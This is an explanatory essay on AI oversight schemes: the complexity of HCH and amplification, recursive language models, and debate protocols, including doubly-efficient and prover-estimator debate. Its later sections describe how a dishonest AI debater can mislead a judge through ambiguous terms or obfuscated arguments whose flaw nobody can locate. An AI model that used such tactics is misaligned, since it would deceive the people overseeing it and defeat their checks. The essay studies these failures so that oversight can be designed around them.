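The questions stay short even when the run is very long. A machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, needs step numbers of at most 31 digits. The head can't be further from its starting point than the number of steps, so cell numbers need at most 31 digits too. Hugh's hardest task is to subtract 1 from a 31-digit number. In general, a machine that runs for 2 to the power of a polynomial needs step numbers with only a polynomial number of digits. Hugh first asks for the state at a step so late that the machine must have finished,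 and assumes that a finished machine keeps its answer. Weak HCH therefore accesses EXP.

With small changes, the proof also covers approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling. In approval-based amplification, H scores M's answers instead of supplying his own. H can work out an answer as before and score M's answer by how close it is to his, so the same model is optimal. In recursive reward modelling, a second model learns to predict the scores. Market making also accesses EXP. Plain imitation of H accesses only P. The standard proof for debate shows that it accesses PSPACE, although a version in which the debaters can cross-examine each other accesses NEXP.

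### 656 calls and 29 questions

If real copies of Hugh carried out this strategy without keeping records, they would repeat a lot of work. Finding the state at step 1 takes four calls, one for the original question and three for questions about step 0. Finding the state at step 2 takes 12, and the totals for steps 3 to 6 are 34, 90, 237 and 656. The 656 calls for step 6 contain only 29 different questions: seven about the state, six about the head and 16 about cells.

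To find the state at one step, Hugh needs both the state and the head's position one step earlier. Each takes the same number of calls to find, so the total at least doubles with every step. After 100 steps, the total is more than 10³⁰ calls, but there are at most 10,201 different questions.

The repetition doesn't affect the theorem, because M answers each question in one step. In practice, distillation would avoid most of it, because a trained model can answer a question it has already learned without consulting again. But in the rounds of training described earlier, correct answers move up only one rank per round, so the six-step machine needs seven rounds, and a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs more than 2¹⁰⁰. At a thousand rounds per second, that would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years.

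The result also depends on very long chains of questions. Irving and colleagues list recursion over an exponentially large tree of polynomial depth as a PSPACE problem. A program can explore such a tree one branch at a time, storing only the calls between its current position and the root. So if a countdown limits HCH to polynomial depth, HCH can't get beyond PSPACE, however many people take part.

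### A strip of any length

With pointers, Hugh can return to the simpler strategy of passing on the machine's whole situation. In strong HCH, a question can contain the state, the symbol under the head, and two pointers, one to the strip on the left of the head and one to the strip on the right. Each pointer leads to the nearest cell and another pointer to the rest of the strip on that side.

At step 4, the small machine is in state A at cell −2 and reads a 0. In the question Hugh receives, #1 might stand for the blank strip on the left and #2 for the strip on the right. Hugh applies the first rule, so the machine writes 1 and moves right. He opens #2 and finds "1, then #3". He creates a new message, #4, containing "1, then #1". Then he asks the next copy about a machine in state B that reads a 1, with #4 on its left and #3 on its right. This step would take him the same amount of work however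 long the strip was.

The machine's tape and running time are now unlimited, so strong HCH accesses R, the class of all problems that a computer can decide. The proof still requires the machine to stop, because it uses induction on the number of steps left. If the machine runs forever, every copy returns the next copy's reply, so a model can give any answer with zero loss, as with the relayed question about the tram.

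Every problem in R has some machine that always stops, so the theorem holds. But anyone relying on the result has to know that their machine always stops, and Turing's theorem rules out a general test for this.

Debate also has a version with pointers. A reader worried that a dishonest debater could use the pointers to keep the judge busy forever. Irving, the debate paper's first author, replied that the debaters may have to do unlimited work in advance, but the judge's work stays within a fixed polynomial bound. He added that a dishonest debater can't force an honest one to do much more work than the honest case requires.

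All of Hubinger's results are lower bounds, meaning they show that a scheme can solve at least the problems in a given complexity class. The bound for weak HCH could therefore be raised from PSPACE to EXP without the earlier result being wrong. Showing that a scheme can't do more requires a separate proof.

### How depth changes what a fixed window can do

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove upper and lower limits on what language models that call themselves can compute. Each call works in its own context and returns only the answer. They measure S, the length of the longest context any one call uses, including the input. They don't limit the total amount of text, and calls waiting for a reply can be kept in outside storage.

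| Levels of calls | What the model can solve, up to constant factors | If S is polynomial in n |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything that takes S steps, and nothing that takes much more than S² | P |
| A fixed number | Everything that takes S cells of memory, and nothing more | PSPACE |
| Unlimited | Everything that takes 2 to the power of S steps, and nothing more | EXP |

The lower bound for unlimited depth uses nearly the same questions about states, positions and cells as above. Yang and colleagues also show that a transformer of fixed size can do each caller's work, including subtracting 1 from a step number and looking up a rule. Their version repeats more questions, so a machine that runs for T steps may need about 4ᵀ calls. They note that storing the answers would remove the repetition, but their basic model has no place to store them.

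A model with a fixed number of levels can also run for exponentially many steps, but it has less memory than a model with unlimited depth, because everything it needs from earlier steps has to fit in its context. With unlimited depth, the model can recompute any cell's contents whenever it needs them, so the strip can be exponentially long.

The upper bounds also apply to more elaborate systems, including ones with several models, tools and a program that decides what each model sees. We can understand the upper bound for unlimited depth by counting the possible contexts. With an alphabet of k symbols, there are only kᴸ texts of length L, so a program could make a table with one entry for each text and fill it in, much as Hugh did for the least fixed point.

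So weak HCH can't get beyond EXP either, as long as its messages have polynomial length and its recursion ends. This doesn't quite settle the question for Hubinger's definition, which also allows strategies in which questions depend on themselves. For those strategies, the table might lack answers to questions that an optimal model has to answer.

According to the second row of the table, a few levels of calls are no better than summarising old text to make room. The theorem assumes that the input fits in the model's context, so it doesn't cover Zhang and colleagues' test on 1,000 documents, where the input was more than twenty times too long and an RLM did much better than an agent that summarised. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion doesn't help a model find a fact in a text it can't read, but the RLM could read the text through its variable.

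### What small models learned

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to solve logic puzzles recursively. Each puzzle lists conditions, such as "either Alice joins the project or Carol does not", and the model must determine whether any set of choices satisfies them all. The model tries one choice, calls itself on the rest of the puzzle, and tries the opposite choice if the call returns "no".

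The model got 98 of 100 easy puzzles right, 95 of 100 medium ones and 64 of 100 hard ones. Its training included no hard puzzles. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the best of the larger models in the comparison scored 52.9 percent on hard puzzles. Those models were prompted without fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of recursion from the effect of fine-tuning. A program that ran the same search without mistakes would score 100 percent at every level.

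The second experiment is a fairer comparison. Three small transformers of the same size learned to prove which player wins from a given position in Go on a 4 × 4 board. They trained on the same proofs, but one kept the whole proof in its context, one erased finished parts and kept only their results, and one used recursive calls.

| | Whole proof in view | Finished parts erased | Recursive calls |
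|---|---|---|---|
| Longest text in view, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |
| Whole proof predicted correctly | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| The same, for longer proofs than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Right winner when working alone | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Right winner and a valid proof | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |

In the two rows on predicting proofs, the models predicted each token from the correct preceding text, so these figures don't measure how well a model recovers from its own mistakes. The last two rows come from 256 positions of the ordinary length, which the models worked on alone. All three nearly always named the right winner, but the model with the whole proof in view often did so without a valid proof.

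These differences can't come from the limits in the theorems, since the proofs were short enough for every model to handle. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* proves that a transformer given the full text can work out which part a recursive call would receive and then follow the same rule, using only a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. But training tends to find the simplest rule that fits the data, and with the full text available, that rule may be a shortcut. For example, if an inner sub-question has the same answer as the whole problem throughout training, the model can learn to copy that answer. A recursive call can't learn this shortcut because it doesn't receive the text that the shortcut relies on.

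### Can a trained model reach the optimum?

A commenter on Hubinger's post thought the theorems were bad news for the schemes. An optimal model for HCH, debate or market making would solve problems outside P, and nobody can build a machine that does this in a reasonable time on large inputs. The existing arguments for the safety of these schemes are about optimal models, so they don't establish that the models we could actually train would be safe.

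The commenter noted that this assumed PSPACE contains problems outside P. The results on EXP make that assumption unnecessary for HCH and market making.

The six-step machine shows that a single mismatch between M's answers and Hugh's can break the guarantee. Suppose M gives the state at step 5 as A instead of B, and its other answers are consistent with this. Hugh then applies the rule for state A and concludes that at step 6 the machine is still running, in state B. M's answers match Hugh's on 28 of the 29 questions, but the final answer is wrong. If the machine ran for 2¹⁰⁰ steps and training covered all the questions equally, M could assign 99 percent probability to one such mistake and still have an average loss below 10⁻²⁹, which is too small to distinguish from zero in any real training run.

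Another commenter replied that the proofs are analogies. If P stands for the problems that H can solve, the objection assumes that nobody can build a machine that solves problems H can't, which is much less plausible. The commenter added that P describes people poorly, since they themselves could solve small logic puzzles of a kind that is probably outside P but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, a problem in P. Irving and colleagues had similarly said that they don't expect practical training to achieve all of PSPACE. They take their theorem to show that, in principle, the human's feedback need not limit what the system can do.

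The analogy leaves out some of the most useful things an AI could do. A third commenter gave the example of estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine design. An AI might invent a fast algorithm for this that nobody had thought of, but the problem would have been in P already, because a problem belongs to P if a fast algorithm for it exists, whether or not anyone knows the algorithm.

The proofs also give little evidence about whether HCH would extend Hugh's judgment, because he only looks up rules in a table and a simple program could take his place. Yudkowsky warned about this kind of step-by-step execution. The commenter who defended the analogy also found these proofs less convincing than the one for debate, because nobody expects a real system to work by simulating a Turing machine, whereas debaters might narrow down a disagreement. Yang and colleagues have a second proof that is closer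 to debate. Each call receives a position in something like a two-player game, makes further calls on the two positions that can follow, and combines the results according to whose turn it is.

The same commenter accepted that trained models won't be optimal but still thought it useful to know what would happen if they were. Engineers have more confidence in a learning algorithm if there is a proof that it would find the best policy given unlimited data and computation, even though they will never have either. Hubinger agreed that an argument about optimal models doesn't automatically apply to real ones. He didn't think this counted against the schemes, and concluded that researchers need guarantees that also hold for models that aren't optimal.

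Some later work at least avoids the need for unlimited computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents proof systems in which a single AI convinces a verifier that it has carried out a computation correctly, and both do a limited amount of work. The computation may consult an oracle, such as a person's judgment. The results cover cases where the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, which human judgment is unlikely to be, and cases where the computation's result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. A long run of Hugh's machine would fail the second condition, because a single wrong use of the rules can change the result.

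## How can a debate test a huge argument by following one path through it?

A debate shows the judge only one path through a tree of arguments. In Irving and colleagues' design, the opponent's job is to ensure that it is the path that matters. Suppose there are 1,024 possible vacation destinations and the judge can compare any two. Alice names one. If a better one exists, Bob names it and wins, so Alice can be sure of winning only if she names the best. The judge makes a single comparison. The other 1,022 never come up, because Bob would have named any that beat both. Amplification would need a tree ten levels deep to find the best by comparing pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

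If Bob names a poor alternative, the judge learns only that Alice's choice is better than that one. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves, but the result of one game is still evidence of which player is stronger.

The debaters also have to stick to their answers. If Alice starts with Alaska, hears Bob's case for Bali and switches to Hawaii, she loses even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. And to win, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points. Irving and colleagues suspect that human judges will find this unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one misleading one, and Alice exposes the misleading one, the judge may still want to side with Bob.

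"AI safety via debate" tested the effect of committing to an answer in advance, using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels. When the liar had to name a false digit at the start, the honest player beat all nine possible lies on 88.9 percent of the images. When the liar could change its answer during the game, the honest player won only 74.4 percent. Neither player could lie about a pixel, though, and both chose their moves by trying them out on the judge, so the experiment is weak evidence about debates in words.

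### Taking turns

Logicians have a notation for arguments in which two sides alternate. They write ∃ for "there exists" and ∀ for "for every". Here is a short example, in which each variable is 0 or 1:

$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\exists z:\quad (x=1\ \text{or}\ y=1)\ \text{and}\ z\neq y .$$

Alice says that the statement is true and Bob says that it is false. She chooses the values for "there exists" and he chooses those for "for every", from left to right. The judge then puts the three values into the formula and checks it. If Alice starts with x = 1, the first condition holds whatever Bob does. After he picks y, she picks the other value for z and wins. If she starts with x = 0, Bob picks y = 0 and the first condition fails. The order of the choices also matters, because if Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, he could set y equal to z, and the statement would be false.

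The judge checks one combination of the variables' values, whether there are three variables with eight possible combinations or a hundred variables with about 10³⁰.

With no moves, the judge must answer alone and can solve only problems in P. One "there exists" gives NP, the class of problems in which the judge can check a proposed solution but may be unable to find one. Each further alternation may add harder problems. If the number of moves can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, the debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues' proof is only two sentences long, because a standard theorem already turns every PSPACE problem into a formula of this kind, which the debaters can then play as a game.

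### Ten choices for 1,024 steps

It is less obvious how a short debate could settle the result of a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose we start with 1, multiply by 3 at every step and keep only the last two digits. The sequence begins 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 43. Alice says the number after 1,024 steps is 21, but it is 81. The judge has time to do only one multiplication.

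Alice must first state the number at the midpoint, step 512. Bob then says which half he disputes, and they repeat this within that half.

| Choice | Steps in dispute | Alice's number at the midpoint | Right number | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,024 | 41 | 41 | second |
| 2 | 512 to 1,024 | 21 | 61 | first |
| 3 | 512 to 768 | 1 | 1 | second |
| 4 | 640 to 768 | 41 | 81 | first |
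| 5 | 640 to 704 | 41 | 41 | second |
| 6 | 672 to 704 | 21 | 61 | first |
| 7 | 672 to 688 | 1 | 1 | second |
| 8 | 680 to 688 | 81 | 81 | second |
| 9 | 684 to 688 | 49 | 29 | first |
| 10 | 684 to 686 | 43 | 43 | second |

Only the step from 685 to 686 is left, where Alice has committed to 43 followed by 49. The judge works out that 3 × 43 is 129, which ends in 29, not 49, so Bob wins.

Bob disputes the first half whenever Alice's midpoint is wrong and the second half whenever it is right. The disputed stretch so always starts with a right number and ends with a wrong one, even once it has shrunk to a single step. Alice can't avoid this by choosing her midpoints cleverly, because if both halves were correct, her final number would be too. If she had told the truth from the start, Bob would have ended at a correct step whatever he chose.

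This is again a formula with alternating moves: there exists a midpoint such that, for either half, there exists a midpoint, and so on, down to a single step, which must be correct. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one choice, so 2¹⁰⁰ steps need 100 choices. But the judge has to read the midpoints, and in general each one is the whole state of a computer's memory, so the calculation can be long but must use little memory.

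Halving also works when the argument branches. If Alice says there are 78,498 primes below a million, she must say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob disputes one of the counts. They repeat this on the disputed half. After at most 20 choices, only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

The honest debater has to do most of the work. An honest Alice must know the right state at every midpoint Bob might ask about, and an honest Bob must recognise a wrong one. If the calculation is 1,024 multiplications, either can do them all. For a calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the debate is still short, but the first midpoint is at step 2⁹⁹, and for many calculations the only known way to find the state there is to run every step up to it. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in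 *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that finding the flawed part of an argument may take far more computation than producing the argument did. A dishonest debater can therefore make an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw nobody can find.

Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who admits a question is too hard and can defend the admission. Suppose a debate about a board game may last only 100 moves, and Alice says this is too few to settle who wins. She then plays to delay the end while Bob tries to win quickly. If he can't win in 100 moves, she was right. The judge can't accept such claims untested, because the debaters could then avoid every question by saying nobody knows.

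### Limits on everyone's work

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limit the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. They consider a computation of T steps, some of which require a person to answer a question, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear. A debate is doubly efficient if an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge does little more work than it takes to read one such question. The number of human judgments should be far smaller than T, and ideally shouldn't depend on T at all.

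Their simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out the whole computation.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and redoes the step, asking a person if the step requires a judgment. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by running the computation once himself. If all her steps are correct, he has nothing to point to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse the halving protocol in this way, and a third protocol for human judgments that vary. Up to constant factors, the limits are:

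| Protocol | Each honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | at most 1 |
| Computation written out | T log T | ℓ log T | at most 1 |
| The same, with judgments that vary | K²T log T | K² + ℓ log T | K² |

Here S is the memory the computation uses and ℓ is the length of a question to a person. K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers.

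These protocols save only the judge's time. Li and colleagues note that if each claim rests on q others and the tree has depth d, a doubly-efficient debate needs one human judgment, but the debaters must still do about qᵈ work. In cousin_it's tree, the debaters would have to work through a billion leaves so that a person could look at one.

The opponent, Bob, is essential because the judge can leave the search for the error to him. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have known protocols that let a weak verifier check an enormous computation by questioning a single untrusted machine. But these protocols require exact instructions for the whole computation, and no one has such instructions for a person's judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite proofs that the main theorems behind these protocols fail once a computation can consult a black box.

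### When people give different answers

Two people may disagree about whether a clause is clear, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Irving and colleagues had already noticed that halving fails when the calculation involves chance. If each of 1,024 steps is a fair coin toss and Alice reports heads every time, Bob can't call any single toss implausible, even though the chance of the whole sequence is 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴.

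Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by not letting Alice choose the outcome. At each step she only states the probability that the answer is "yes". A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob then each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The step counts as "yes" if the result is no larger than the probability Alice stated. As long as one of the numbers is random, the result is too, and the other debater can't influence it.

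Bob may object to any probability that Alice states. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning. She leaves one out and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people whether they see a clear flaw, and Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to 3/4.

Small errors at every step could still add up, but the third protocol works if changing the probabilities of the human answers changes the final probability by at most K times the largest of those changes. The number of human judgments then grows with K² instead of T. A computation that returns the answer to a single question has a K of about 1. One that returns "yes" only if the answers to 100 questions are all "yes" can have a K of 100. K² is then 10,000, so it would be easier to ask a human all 100 questions.

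Even when K is 1, the fixed number of human judgments is about 20 million, because the published protocol requires 192d² log 100 answers to the disputed question, where d is 150K. The proof would probably still work with fewer, but the judge has to detect errors of 1/600 in a probability, and even an estimate based on 90,000 yes-or-no answers can have a typical error of that size. The theorem also guarantees the right verdict only three times in five, so the developers would have to repeat the debate and take a majority vote.

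People have to answer only during training, and only when Bob objects. After training, the developers would run the debate without people and trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be assuming too much about the debaters, who must predict human judgments very accurately. They also assume that a person with enough time could have checked every step, but a powerful system might reach a right answer that has no explanation a person could check.

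### 23 bits out of a million

A judge who asks a person only once still has to find and read the disputed step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge has to read, this time without limits on the debaters' computing power. The judge and the debaters all know a yes-or-no function f, but only the debaters know its input, a string of n bits, at the start. The debaters take turns writing messages. The judge can read any bit of the input or the messages, and can use the bits already read to choose the next one. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the judge can read and still always reach the right verdict, provided that one debater plays honestly and well. The messages can be any length, since only the bits the judge reads count.

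Suppose the question is whether a string of a million bits contains an odd number of 1s. A circuit can work this out with 999,999 gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs 1 if they differ. Alice says that the number of 1s is even, so the last gate should output 0, and she writes down the output of every gate. Bob then names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs, or points to the last gate if Alice has written 1 there. Naming one gate out of a million takes 20 bits. The judge reads these, then the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one gate must give her away. In the same way, for any function with a circuit of s gates,

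$$DQC(f)\le\log_2 s+3 .$$

The judge can't do much better. There is one possible first bit to look at, two possible second bits (depending on the first bit's value), four possible third bits, and so on. A judge who looks at ℓ bits therefore has at most 2^ℓ − 1 places to look, whatever the debaters write. Any of the million input bits could change the answer, so each must be one of those places. So ℓ must be at least 20, because 2¹⁹ is only 524,288. In general, if a function depends on all n of its input bits, the judge must look at no fewer than log₂ n bits. A judge who picks bits at random and makes mistakes up to a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3.

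For harder problems, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from the 2018 theorem that any PSPACE problem has a debate of polynomial length that a polynomial-time judge can decide. That judge might need to read the whole debate, so Alice does the judging as well. She writes down the output of every gate in a circuit that would reach the verdict, and Bob points to a mistake. If the circuit has m gates, the real judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits, which is at most a fixed multiple of log n because m is a polynomial in n. Repeating this step doesn't help, since the new judge's circuit may be as large as the old one.

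The converse also holds. A judge who reads at most a log n bits, for some fixed a, can look in at most about nᵃ places across all possible debates. The debaters can skip the rounds that the judge would never read in any of them, which leaves a debate of polynomial length, and a table of polynomial size can describe the judge's behavior. The functions that need at most a fixed multiple of log n bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, the version of PSPACE in which the computer may also receive a polynomial-size table prepared in advance for each input length.

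Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for inputs of a million bits, about 20 queries are enough however complex the problem is. Their formula gives this number only if the circuit has roughly as many gates as the input has bits. If the circuit has n² gates, where n is the number of input bits, the judge may need 43 bits, and with n³ gates it may need 63, both still tiny fractions of the input.

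The formula also connects debates to the much older problem of proving that some computations need large circuits. If someone showed that a function needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits, its circuits would need at least 8n gates, because a smaller circuit would allow a shorter debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the best known bound for an explicit problem at about 5n, so a bound of 8n would have been a breakthrough.

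In November 2026, *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) went well past 8n by a different method, with a theorem that some problem in P needs more gates than any fixed multiple of its input length. The key step came from an unreleased OpenAI model's paper on matrix multiplication. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians had to point out what it implied. To prove anything new about circuits, a bound on debates would now have to exceed log₂ n by an amount that keeps growing with n. The theorem doesn't show that any debate needs more bits, because a debater can write down a solution that a circuit would have to find.

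### What one bit can cost

Debate query complexity counts the bits the judge reads, regardless of how hard each one is to check. The judge can quickly check a gate in the parity circuit, but a bit in a debate about a contract might record whether a clause is fair, which a lawyer might need a week to decide. The count also doesn't measure the judge's accuracy, and if the judge checks the disputed step incorrectly, the wrong side wins, however few bits the judge read.

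Irving and colleagues give an example of a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debaters narrow the dispute until they agree that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, and disagree only about whether a certain left adjoint of a forgetful functor is unique. The judge doesn't know what these words mean, but can see that the conclusion follows. Alice can't reject an earlier statement, because she has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and say that only experiments can show whether people are good at checking such steps.

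Even when the verdict is right, the debaters also have some freedom in what they say. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study the protocol in which Alice states probabilities. Because the judge accepts small errors, she can shift each probability slightly up or down to tell the judge something unrelated to the question, and still win. Each shift conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also check for errors that keep going in the same direction, which would limit this particular strategy but give the judge more work.

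## What if a dishonest debater chooses how the question is split?

In the debate about 1,024 multiplications, the rules set where Alice split her argument, and Bob could find the wrong half by doing the calculation himself. Most questions have no midpoint, so whoever makes the argument also chooses its parts, and a dishonest debater can choose parts that her opponent can't check.

### Debates about icebergs

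This happened in debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in late 2019, which *Writeup* describes. People took the roles of both the AI systems and the judge. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Both debaters understood the physics. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one. The judges didn't know the physics and had at most ten minutes to read the debate. The target was for them to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time.

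Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions and change the subject. The researchers therefore introduced a structure in which each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the debate moves to one disputed claim. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last claim.

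Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The debater took "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone if the opponent denied that the displacement increased, and the ice and air together if the opponent denied that the water spilled over.

The remedy was cross-examination, which lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent taken from the moment of the original claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the claim has since come under attack. If the copies always give an unclear term the same meaning, the honest debater attacks whichever part that meaning makes false. If they give it different meanings, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so when an answer surprised the other side, human debaters could instead go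 back to the earlier point and replay the debate from there. Barnes and colleagues found that this seemed to help, but a dishonest debater could still win with an argument in which every term was clear.

### One false step

Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020). Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, so they know the argument contains a flaw, but neither knows where. To build one, the dishonest debater looks for a relevant sub-claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends each of those statements the same way.

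Formal logic shows why this works. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, her first claim is wrong, and if A is true, her second is. She then uses two more unsettled statements, B and C, to split both claims again:

1. B implies A.
2. If claim 1 is true, so is A.
3. C implies that A implies F.
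4. If claim 3 is true, then A implies F.

In logic, "B implies A" is false only when B is true and A is false. So exactly one of the four claims is false:

| The facts | The false claim |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | 1 |
| A false, B false | 2 |
| A true, C true | 3 |
| A true, C false | 4 |

Bob can't settle A, B or C, so he can only give each claim a one-in-four chance of being the false one. Each further round of splitting doubles the number of claims, reaching 1,024 after ten rounds, but still only one of them is false.

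Suppose an argument has about 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Bob has to choose at random, so he finds the false step about once in 1,000 debates and otherwise ends at a true one. A judge who starts with even odds that the argument is flawed, and then sees one correct step, should lower the probability of a flaw only from 50 percent to 49.97 percent. The debate ends after about ten splits and the judge reads only one short claim, but learns almost nothing about whether the argument is flawed.

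Finding the false step with 95 percent probability takes about 3,000 repeated debates, with a new random choice each time, so checking all 1,000 steps once would take less work.

Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so their evidence is worked examples rather than measured failure rates.

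### Why better rules didn't help

Cross-examination makes Alice commit to what each step means, so that Bob can attack the flaw once he knows where it is. But here neither debater knows where it is. Alice's copies can answer every question consistently, and questioning them doesn't help Bob choose a step to attack.

Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring. Suppose a step has a 98 percent chance of being true, and Alice says 99.99 percent while her opponent says 98 percent. If the judge prefers whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, Alice wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater by the logarithm of that probability. Alice then scores 0.02 points more than her opponent in each of those 98 debates and 5.3 points less in each of the other two. Honesty therefore scores better on average, but only because a false step occasionally turns up, and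 that happens less often in a larger argument.

The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because many honest arguments look the same. If Alice presents 1,000 correct steps, a dishonest Bob can say that one of them must be wrong but that he doesn't know which. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of each of two honest physics arguments for comparison. Each already contained about 30 claims, and the debaters' probabilities for the most basic claims differed by at most a few points, such as 100 percent against 96. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim about unfamiliar physics.

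They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. If the debaters can do only polynomial work, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems with a proof short enough to write out and check with the help of random choices. The 2018 theorem covered all of PSPACE, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

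Amplification has the same weakness when a decomposition includes questions the model can't answer, as a reply under Barnes and Christiano's post explains. Such a decomposition may look just like a good one at the top level, and the overseer can't always tell them apart without checking every branch.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how developers might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. It names obfuscated arguments as the main reason a debate might not give the same result as a check of the full argument, and points to prover-estimator debate, a protocol that first appeared in 2025, as a possible solution. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected version of the protocol. Alice, the prover, splits the claim and decides which part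 to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely the parts are to be true.

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts.
4. A trusted random draw picks a combination according to Bob's probabilities, and a fixed rule determines whether the claim would then be true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
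5. Alice chooses a part, and they return to step 2 with that part as the claim.
6. When a part is simple enough, a person judges it directly, and this judgment replaces the random draw.

Let $\hat p$ be Bob's earlier probability, and let z be 1 if the result is "true" and 0 if it is "false". With k levels of splitting left, Alice's reward is

$$r_k=\frac{a\,(z-\hat p)}{\rho^{k}},$$

where a is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob's reward is the negative of hers. The number ρ describes how fragile the argument may be. Because k counts down to zero, the stakes increase by a factor of ρ each round. Alice also gets an opening payment of $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where d is the total number of levels, if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

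Suppose Alice says that a huge number N is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. A quick test tells both debaters that N isn't prime, but it doesn't produce a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. Under the old rules, Bob would have to name the range that does. (Barnes and Christiano, who use a similar example, doubt that it would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes.)

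Under the new rules, Bob opens with a probability of 0 that N is prime, so Alice gets no opening payment. He then says that exactly one range contains the factor and that all ten are equally likely, so each range has a 90 percent chance of being empty. Every draw from these probabilities makes Alice's claim false, which matches his opening probability of 0.

Alice picks a range, says that a 90 percent chance of it being empty is too low, and splits it into ten. Bob replies that there is a 90 percent chance that all ten are empty and a 10 percent chance that one of them contains the factor, with each equally likely. Ignoring the stakes, Alice gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. After another split, Bob says that each of the final ranges is 99.9 percent likely to be empty. If Alice says that this is too low, then in every 1,000 debates she gains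 0.001 in each of 999 and loses 0.999 in the other. Bob never finds the factor, but Alice gains nothing on average by challenging his odds.

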